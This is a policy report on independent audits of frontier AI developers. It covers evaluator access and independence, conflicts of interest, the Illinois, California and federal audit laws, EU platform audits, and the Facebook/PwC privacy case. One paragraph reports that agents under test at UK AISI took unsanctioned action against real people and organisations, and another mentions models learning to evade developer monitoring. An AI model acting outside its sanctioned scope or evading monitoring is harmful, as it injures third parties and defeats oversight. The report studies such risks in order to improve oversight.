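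Developers' control over publication is a more direct threat. OpenAI reviewed METR's Sol post under an informal understanding that the review was for confidentiality, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Anthropic could have vetoed the two 2026 reviews. METR made one minor criticism vaguer to protect information about training, but Anthropic let a very critical review of its survey appear. Readers can't tell whether an assessor softened a draft to avoid a veto, so even an unused veto can mislead them. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. In future, METR wants to limit developers to redacting sensitive information, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

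Developers also decide how much time assessors get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, but then got only four days. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, which says at least 20 business days are often necessary. According to NPR, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators have to rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

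The assessors are small but growing quickly. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. More money should let assessors hire, but they won't immediately have staff who know how a frontier developer works from the inside.

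A government body like UK AISI doesn't need fees from developers, and it has published unfavourable findings, such as Astra's supply-chain attacks in simulations. But on 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking skills, and discovered that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed this in its *Incident Report* (2026), and by October it had changed its security and described the work that remained. An assessor that tests dangerous models without adequate containment can become a source of risk, so someone also needs to check the assessors' safeguards.

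### Embedded evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Such access could solve some of the problems with evidence. For example, METR believes that ordinary pre-release testing cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to internal systems.

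Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for their work directly because of its "importance and urgency", though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would fund themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

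Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. An unfavourable finding by Faculty could therefore damage its parent company's other work as well as its own contract. NPR notes that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. The evaluators may still be honest, but outsiders cannot confirm that. Working alongside the people they assess could also make the evaluators slower to criticise.

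The first public dispute over evaluators' contact with staff came in October. According to CNBC, OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

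OpenAI disputed this description. It said that it was committed to embedding external assessors, that working closely with independent organisations remained a core part of its safety work, and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

Both accounts of the dismissals could be true, because an employee who tells an evaluator something important may also break a confidentiality policy. The public can't judge whether OpenAI acted fairly without knowing what the employees shared or what the evaluators had a right to see. Either way, the effect on other staff matters for audits, because auditors learn a lot from employees who volunteer what the documents leave out, and employees who fear for their jobs won't do that.

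A contract could prevent some of this by stating in advance what staff may tell the assessor and giving them a private way to say it. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic included a modest version of this arrangement, in which METR could contact volunteers privately. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks.

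### The argument from credit rating agencies

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments set safety standards and license private verifiers to test whether developers meet them. Developers who choose to take part would get some protection from liability. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that these verifiers would compete for clients by being fast and cheap, and that safety would suffer.

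Scholl's main evidence is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an analyst refused to grade a package AAA, the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would lose business immediately, while the penalties for being too generous would come about a decade later and would never be large enough to threaten the agency's survival. So the agencies gave high grades to risky loans. Scholl points out that the agencies had government certification, as Fathom's verifiers would.

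He thinks penalties for accountants are also too weak. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000, about the price of one or two AAL-1 audits. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the failed energy company Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

Shopping for an auditor is harmful even if every auditor is honest. If five auditors each have a 10% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, a developer that must accept whichever auditor it gets will pass 10% of the time. If the developer can quietly drop an auditor who objects and try the next, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, it will pass about 41% of the time. Competition for business also gave the rating agencies a reason to become more lenient.

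The argument is convincing where the developer chooses the auditor, pays the auditor and can end the engagement without telling anyone. It applies less well to METR, which takes no fees and has published a review that found a developer's evidence inadequate. But a developer can still withhold access from METR, which might have the same effect as withholding a fee.

One possible remedy is an independence rule that bars auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit. This would prohibit an arrangement like Accenture's, and several legislatures are considering rules of this general kind. Disclosure, as under AEF-1, is easier to introduce, but readers only learn that a conflict exists. Developers could also be required to disclose every auditor they had dismissed and why, which would make shopping for a lenient auditor much harder to hide. Even under these rules, auditors would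 still want to keep paying clients.

Changing who pays would deal with that more directly. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to pay auditors it assigns at random. Scholl acknowledges that people discussed mandatory random assignment as part of the solution for rating agencies, but objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verifiers improve their methods. This is a real drawback, but probably a tolerable one. The public body could give more work to auditors that find problems others miss, and philanthropists and governments already pay for much of the research on testing. Auditors would also need a legal right of access, or developers could still punish them by cooperating less.

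Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, agrees that auditors could become dependent on the big laboratories and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes government oversight, including the power to take away a verifier's licence. Scholl would reply that certification didn't keep the rating agencies honest. Whether oversight keeps auditors honest probably depends on whether the regulator acts before a disaster. A regulator that reopened a sample of finished audits each year, and repeated some of the tests, could catch careless work long before anyone was hurt. It would need staff at least as skilled as the auditors, and those people are scarce.

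Insurers and customers might also demand strict audits, since they lose money if a model causes harm, but Scholl doubts that customers would. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes because a fire could destroy the buyer's property, but a company buying AI may take minimal safety work as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who are not customers. Insurers have a stronger reason to care, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that concentrates on the larger one.

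## What audit laws and bills require

No American state has passed an audit law that requires anyone to conclude that a frontier model is safe. Illinois will require yearly audits of whether developers follow its rules, and California will regulate auditors but not require developers to hire them. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have an outside body judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The European Union already requires yearly audits of large online platforms, but not of AI models.

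| Instrument | Status in autumn 2026 | What the assessor must conclude | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Whether the developer has substantially complied with part of the act | Yearly |
| California SB 813 | Law; rules for designating auditors due by 2028 | Nothing, because it compels no audit | Not applicable |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | The results of any audit a company commissions on its compliance with state law | Whenever a company commissions one |
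| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | Continuously |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Not set in any technical detail | Not set in any technical detail |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code | The results of tests on a model | For each model, with exceptions |
| EU Digital Services Act | Law, with audits under way | Whether a platform complied with each duty | Yearly |

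### What Illinois auditors will report

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The audit clause applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois General Assembly enacted the clause unchanged from the engrossed bill.

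The criteria are the requirements of Section 10 of the act. Under that section, a developer must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally
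- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

The audit clause mentions only "this Section", although Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe the audit as covering the whole act. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor could therefore report full compliance by a developer that had failed to report an incident on time, unless the developer's framework also promised to meet that deadline.

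Section 10 lists ten topics that the framework must address, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the security of model weights. It doesn't specify how strict the developer must be on any of them, so the auditor mostly checks compliance rather than whether the framework is adequate.

The ban on false statements brings the auditor a little closer to judging the safety case. If the developer publishes its claim that Tern gives a novice no meaningful help, the auditor has to consider whether that claim is false or misleading. The ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest, careful developer could be wrong about Tern without breaking the law. A developer would find its claim much harder to defend if it had hidden a second test run with a higher score.

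The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also describe any material deviations, explain them, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the rules. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. In an invented example for Tern, the conclusion might read:

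> The developer substantially complied with Section 10 during 2028. We found one material deviation. In March, staff took up to three days to review flagged accounts, although the framework requires review within 24 hours. The developer attributes this to a shortage of reviewers. We recommend that it hire more before its next release.

The Illinois act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviation", and it seems to allow an auditor to find both in the same report. An accountant who found a material problem would state it in the conclusion itself, after the words "except for". Under the Illinois wording, a developer could quote the finding of substantial compliance and leave out the material deviations, though anyone could look up the published report.

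### Assurance, timing and penalties in Illinois

The act doesn't specify a level of assurance. A signed description of whether a company has complied sounds like a positive opinion, which would mean reasonable assurance. American attestation standards for accountants also suggest reasonable assurance, because they have traditionally barred accountants from giving limited assurance on compliance with a law. But the auditor doesn't have to be an accountant. A firm of AI evaluators might interview some staff, read some documents and describe the developer as substantially compliant. Two reports with the same conclusion could therefore deserve very different amounts of confidence. Each report must state the auditor's methods and the information they reviewed, so a reader could work out roughly how much assurance it gives.

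The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The act doesn't specify whether this includes running the model with its safeguards off. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for auditors to record their evidence and for anyone else to check their work.

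The timing makes the audit a poor guide to a release decision. Suppose the developer releases Tern in February 2028 and receives its audit report in December. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. By then, Tern may have been on sale for almost a year, or a newer model may have replaced it. At release, the public would have only the developer's own summary of its risk assessments. The first audits will also have little history to examine, because the duties to comply with a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028.

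A developer that fails to get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost at least about that much. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives developers some reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to promise less in them. For example, a developer that promises to review flagged accounts within 24 hours risks a fine if it takes three days. If it promises only to review them "as appropriate", it risks almost nothing, and its auditor will struggle to identify any deviation.

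### The objection that no standards exist

NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, opposed the audit requirement while the bill was before the legislature. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argues that developers can't comply with the requirement. The act requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist for frontier model safety. Nobody certifies or licenses AI safety auditors either, and the act doesn't create a way to do so. She concludes that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk a fine. NetChoice wanted the legislature to remove the requirement, or at least to commission a study and wait until standards and auditors existed.

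CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology firms, also warned of practical problems with the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Part of Bos's objection concerns two tests that aren't in the final act. She asks how an auditor could judge an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, or a risk to child safety that depends on a child's distress. She also fears that audits will burden startups, but a company with revenues below $500 million doesn't need one.

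Auditing standards are different from safety standards. ISAE 3000, an auditing standard, already sets out how to do assurance work on almost any subject. A safety standard would specify how low Tern's test score must be, but the profession has no generally accepted one. An Illinois auditor can often do without one, because their job under the law is to check whether the developer kept its own promises. For example, they can check that staff reviewed accounts within 24 hours by examining a sample of records.

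The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly calls the audit "relatively modest". It adds that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and expects the law to speed up work on standards. That seems plausible, because auditors have had little reason to develop methods for a service that nobody had to buy. But a legislature can easily drop such a requirement. New York's RAISE Act originally included an audit, which negotiators removed after months of heavy lobbying by the industry.

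Bos is still right that in American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" ordinarily means the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't fit this work. The act doesn't specify which standards to use instead. An auditor could reasonably choose ISAE 3000, the American attestation standards or an AI evaluator's own methods, and the amount of work could depend on that choice.

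Vague frameworks are a bigger problem than missing auditing standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complains that several developers make commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. A careful auditor would normally turn down work that lacks suitable criteria, but the Illinois act doesn't oblige any particular auditor to accept the work, so the developer could look for a less careful one.

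Illinois could prevent much of this without a new law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The guidance could recommend a level of assurance and define what counts as a material deviation. It couldn't make a lenient framework strict, so the center also wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks.

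### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two bills on September 9, 2026. The first, SB 813, sets up a way for the state to recognise competent auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the agency to consider, among other things, whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and remains independent of the companies it assesses. A designated organization must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require a yearly report on any model.

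SB 813 explicitly does not require a developer to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. Its main incentive for an audit applies in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that an audit took place under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Earlier versions of California's SB 813 would have given developers much more protection from liability. One offered civil immunity for harm from a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

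Suppose a family sues Tern's developer after an attack. A certificate could have ended the case under immunity, while the presumption would have required the family to prove that the developer was careless. Under the final law, the developer can present its audit as evidence, and the family can reply that the auditor never asked whether the 50% mark was in the right place. The court then decides how much weight to give the audit. This approach is sensible when an audit opinion covers only some claims in a safety case, because immunity would have treated the opinion as covering all of them.

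The clause refers to whether an audit "has been performed", not to its result. A developer whose audit was critical could therefore try to use it too, though the other side would presumably quote the criticisms. Cooley warns that audit findings can become evidence in lawsuits. Where audits are voluntary, a developer that expects bad findings may prefer not to have one.

The legislature also dropped plans for the state to write safety standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes an earlier version under which a commission would have created a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors to use. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August 24 amendments that removed both. Under the final law, working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help the agency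 identify standards.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California's law on frontier models doesn't require audits, so at first the register may matter mainly for voluntary audits.

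The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what the auditor must give the company:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- its results, and the documents needed to show the basis for them
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate
- a description of whether the company followed its internal safety standards, where these are within the scope
- the audit's limitations, including matters the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
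- a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's requirements

The signature covers how the auditor did the work, whereas in Illinois it certifies the results. The rule on limitations is probably more useful. An evaluator who got less time than agreed, as SecureBio did with Astra, would have to disclose any material gap this left. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the company or the evaluator to publish it, so readers may see only the parts the company chooses to quote.

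AB 1405 comes close to addressing NetChoice's complaint. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so they don't have to follow standards that nobody has written. The law doesn't specify a level of assurance. Licensed accountants can meet its reporting rules by following their profession's attestation standards, and their reports should at least show which level of assurance they gave, but other auditors' reports may not.

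Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws are a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected. She also said that safety audits work best when expectations are defined, a task California has so far left to its working groups.

### The FRONTIER Act and the adequacy of safeguards

The FRONTIER Act would require independent auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Each "very large" frontier developer would have to hire an independent verification organization that the federal government licenses and oversees. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the organization would continually assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations "achieve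 acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* likewise reports that the organization would have to determine whether the safeguards are rigorous enough. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* also describes annual independent audits for large developers.

An Illinois auditor could give Tern's developer a good report for following a lenient framework, but a federal verifier would have to object if that framework left too much risk. The federal verifier's judgment is closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that a reactor is safe to run than to an accountant's opinion on a statement, although the verifier would be a private organization hired by the company it assesses.

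Licensing the verifiers wouldn't give them an accepted way to measure the overall risk of releasing a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" a defined term, which is better than leaving the developer to define it. But two verifiers would need a definition that led to specific tests and limits in order to agree. Without one, a verifier's conclusion would be an expert judgement, like METR's view that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Such a judgement could still be useful to a regulator, as long as nobody mistook it for an audit opinion with reasonable assurance.

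Ongoing assessment would at least suit fast-changing models better than a yearly audit. The bill would also allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

In mid-September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He said Congress could combine the bill with related AI bills for a floor vote in December. OpenAI supports the audit provision but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

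Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed it in time, the Illinois audits might never begin in their present form. The Illinois act already lets a developer comply through a federal law the state designates as equivalent. One condition is that the federal law requires audits of incident reporting, which the state's own audits don't cover.

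### Voluntary commitments

The White House accord of September 2026 commits developers to much less. It is voluntary and leaves open what kind of outside work counts. A company could claim to have kept its commitment by obtaining reasonable assurance on its compliance with its framework, or by hiring a firm to run a week of tests.

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific about testing. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A developer can skip these tests only if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

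The evaluators report test results, but the code doesn't require them to give an opinion on whether the developer followed it or to provide limited or reasonable assurance. The results go into a report to the EU's AI Office, which can draw its own conclusions. For Tern, an external evaluator might repeat the 200-question test and report a score of 41%. The developer would then argue that this is low enough, and the AI Office would decide whether it agrees. The code therefore provides evidence before release that the Illinois audit doesn't, but no independent conclusion on the developer's argument as a whole.

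### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest working precedent for what Illinois is about to try. Cooley also makes the comparison, but notes that the act isn't specific to AI. The act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the act's duties and any codes of conduct it has joined.

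The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how to conduct these audits. It requires reasonable assurance, which it defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor must consider inherent, control and detection risk, much as an accountant would. Illinois could have settled one of the main uncertainties about its audits by adding a similar definition.

The regulation defines a materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, alone or together, would reasonably affect the auditor's findings, conclusions or opinion. Accountants instead ask whether an error could influence the people who use the report. The EU definition is somewhat circular, because it depends on the auditor's conclusions, and the auditor needs to know what is material before reaching them. It also leaves the auditor to choose the threshold. If a platform must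 explain its decision each time it removes a post and fails to do so in 3% of cases, an auditor with a 5% threshold could pass it, but one with a 2% threshold would not.

The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the act's duties negative, so a platform that breaks one minor rule gets the same overall result as one that breaks most of the rules. "Substantially complied" in Illinois has the opposite fault, because the overall result could be reassuring despite a serious failure. For a frontier developer, separate conclusions would be more informative than either overall result.

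The duties on systemic risk are the most relevant to AI. Platforms have to assess how their services might contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An auditor can easily check that a platform did the assessment on time and covered the required topics. The regulation also requires reasonable assurance on whether the measures are effective, which means the auditor has to judge their adequacy.

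This has the same difficulty as a safety case. If a platform cuts the share of illegal goods among its listings from 2% to 1%, one auditor might call its measures effective and another might expect 0.1%. Under the regulation, the platform tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor can comment on them. These benchmarks give the auditor something to measure against, but they also bring back the problem of companies writing their own criteria.

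If EU auditors can't audit a particular duty or reach an opinion on it, they must explain why in the report. This rule would be valuable in AI audits, because the evidence doesn't support a conclusion on many questions about a model's future behaviour. The Illinois act has no similar provision, though an auditor could presumably explain a missing conclusion when describing the methods used.

The EU also does more to make companies respond. After an audit that isn't fully positive, a platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. It must publish the audit report, its risk assessment and its response within three months of receiving the audit, with confidential material removed. In Illinois, the developer doesn't have to respond to the auditor's recommendations. A platform that breaks the Digital Services Act can be fined up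 to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. For a company with revenues of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $30 million, thirty times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

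## What readers infer from a clean opinion

Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, anyone will be able to look up a redacted report on a large developer, but most people will probably hear only that the developer passed. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what such people believe and what the auditor attests, and they have argued for fifty years about who should close it.

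### The three parts of the gap

In 1974 Liggio coined the term "expectation gap" for the difference between how accountants and the people who use accounts think auditors should perform. Lee and Ali's *The 'Knowledge Gap' and 'Deficient Performance Gap' between Auditors and Corporate Managers* explains that the Cohen Commission, an inquiry into auditors' responsibilities, widened the idea in 1978 by also considering whether the public expects or needs more than auditors can reasonably accomplish.

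In 1993 Porter divided the gap into three parts, which *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* sets out. Each part has a counterpart in frontier AI:

- **Unreasonable expectations** concern duties that society expects but that no auditor could reasonably perform. A customer who thinks a clean opinion on Tern rules out a catastrophe has such an expectation, because no available evidence could support that conclusion.
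- **Deficient standards** leave out duties that auditors could reasonably perform. The Illinois audit doesn't cover whether a developer reported its safety incidents on time, although an auditor could easily compare the dates.
- **Deficient performance** concerns duties that auditors already have but seem to carry out badly. An auditor who found a useful answer in a transcript marked "blocked", and signed without investigating, would be failing in a duty under ISAE 3000.

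Porter tested this scheme with a postal survey in New Zealand in 1989. The survey covered groups with an interest in auditors' work, according to *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*. She sorted individual duties into the three parts and estimated each part's share of the gap. The third part depends on how well people think auditors perform, so a scandal could widen it even if auditors were working as carefully as before.

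The boundary between the first two parts can move. It would be unreasonable to expect an AAL-1 team to find a test run that Tern's developer had hidden. If developers kept test-run registers that their own staff couldn't edit, that expectation would become reasonable, and a standard that didn't require auditors to check the register would be deficient.

*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report by the accountancy body ACCA based on a survey of 11,000 members of the public, divides the gap differently, into a knowledge gap, a performance gap and an evolution gap. The evolution gap concerns how audits should develop. ACCA warns that many people mistake the performance gap for the whole expectation gap. It also suggests that auditors' performance may be improving without the public noticing, so better work alone might not change what readers believe.

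### Facebook's clean privacy reports

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived its users. Its privacy settings appeared to let people share information only with friends, but if a friend installed an app, the app's developer could collect that information too.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an independent assessor, approved by an FTC official, to examine it. The first report would cover six months and each later one two years, for twenty years. Next TV's *Facebook Settles Privacy Issues With FTC* told readers that the audits were also meant to ensure the privacy of consumers' information.

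The FTC's order required every report to certify that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy. Here the controls provide the reasonable assurance, not the auditor, so a reader who knew the term's accounting definition would have misapplied it. The order gave no wording for a programme that fell short, so an assessor who found serious failures would have had to refuse to certify it or depart from the required wording.

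Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. According to Facebook (2013), PwC spent fifteen weeks at the company's headquarters and held more than 65 in-person meetings for the first assessment. PwC gave a clean opinion, then gave another for the two years to February 11, 2015 (PwC, 2015).

The third opinion, in PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2017), covers February 12, 2015, to February 11, 2017. PwC dated the report April 12, 2017, the last day the order allowed. The opinion repeats the FTC's wording and adds some limits, which MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reproduces. PwC found the controls effective "in all material respects", judging them against Facebook's own description of its privacy programme, "set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC (2017) also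 excluded legal compliance from its work and restricted the report's use to Facebook's management and the FTC.

By December 2015, ten months into the period the opinion covers, Facebook knew that a researcher had improperly sold user data to Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked on political campaigns. The data covered tens of millions of users. EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the PwC reports through freedom of information requests, puts the number at 87 million and dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016. The SEC (2019) alleged that Facebook nevertheless told investors until mid-March 2018 that such misuse was only a hypothetical risk.

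A Delaware judge, citing testimony by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later wrote that when the company discovered the misuse, it did not carry out an audit or tell its users or the FTC (Stempel, 2019). It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC. CBS News found no answer in the heavily redacted published copy of the 2017 report.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that how severely and quickly Facebook punished developers for breaking its rules depended partly on how much money they brought in, and that Facebook never told its assessor this. In 2012 there were more than 36 million outside apps on Facebook's platform, and the company generally relied on these punishments rather than screening developers before giving them data. An automated tool checked that an app had a working link to a privacy policy, but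 Facebook didn't check what the policy contained.

PwC could have confirmed that Facebook had a procedure for punishing developers and that staff used it. To notice the favouritism, it would have needed to compare how Facebook treated similar violations by large and small partners. The complaint also alleges that dozens of developers kept private access to friends' data after April 2015, when Facebook had said such access would end, and that some still had it in June 2018.

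The FTC's staff were unsure what the opinions covered, even though the FTC had ordered the assessments, approved the assessor and written the conclusion. In June 2015 and again in June 2017, they wrote to ask how the assessment had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. Facebook (2015) replied and enclosed a letter in which PwC explained that it hadn't included affiliates that operated independently, but had tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them.

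### Which part of the gap the case shows

Facebook's case mainly shows deficient standards. An assessor could reasonably have tested how Facebook treated developers who broke its rules, but the 2012 order didn't specifically require it. The order allowed any methods the profession generally accepted, and PwC used Facebook's own description of the programme.

The FTC's response supports this reading. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order. According to the FTC (2019), the order bars Facebook from misrepresenting facts to its assessor and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. It also requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's assertions. If the FTC had thought people had merely misunderstood the old reports, it could have published an explanation.

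PwC may also have performed badly. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Consolidated Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2018) alleges that PwC took Facebook's assertions as fact without an appropriate investigation. The allegation seems too sweeping, because PwC's report has a section on the tests it performed on each control, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether those tests were good enough. If Facebook also hid its favouritism towards valuable developers, careful work might not have exposed it.

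Some of the public's expectations were also unreasonable. An assessor who visits every two years can't ensure that nobody misuses data, particularly data that has already left the company. It was more reasonable to expect an assessor to find out how Facebook responded to misuse it knew about.

### An opinion on Tern, phrase by phrase

Suppose an auditor gives reasonable assurance on two of the claims in Tern's safety case. The report is addressed to the developer's board and a regulator:

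> We have examined the developer's safety case for Tern, as configured on 1 March, against the developer's safety framework. Our work covered the reported test score and blocking rate. We obtained sufficient appropriate evidence for our opinion, including written representations from the developer. In our opinion, the two reported results are fairly stated in all material respects.

A customer, a legislator and an insurer might each read more into a clean opinion than the auditor attested. The inferences below are predictions, not survey results.

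| Phrase | A customer may infer | A legislator may infer | An insurer may infer | What the auditor attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fairly stated in all material respects" | Tern is safe. | Tern meets a public standard of safety. | A large claim is unlikely. | The developer reported two test results correctly, apart from errors too small to matter to the board or the regulator. |
| "the developer's safety case for Tern" | The developer's other products passed too. | The auditor examined the whole company, including models it uses internally. | The developer protects its weights from theft. | The opinion covers two results for one version of one model. |
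| "as configured on 1 March" | Tern is still the same today. | The finding holds until the next yearly audit. | The finding holds for the length of the policy. | The results were correct for the version that existed on that date. |
| "evidence that is sufficient and appropriate" | Nobody could have fooled the auditor. | The auditor searched the company for hidden tests. | Fraud can be ruled out when setting the price. | The evidence was persuasive enough for an opinion, though forgery or collusion might have defeated it. |
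| "In our opinion" | The auditor recommends Tern. | Independent experts approved the release. | The auditor would have objected to a reckless release. | The auditor reached a conclusion on the two results and none on whether to release Tern. |

The easiest inference is probably that Tern is safe, because "safety case" and "clean opinion" sound conclusive together. To avoid it, a reader would have to know that the developer wrote the framework and that the auditor gave no opinion on whether a score below 50% makes a model harmless.

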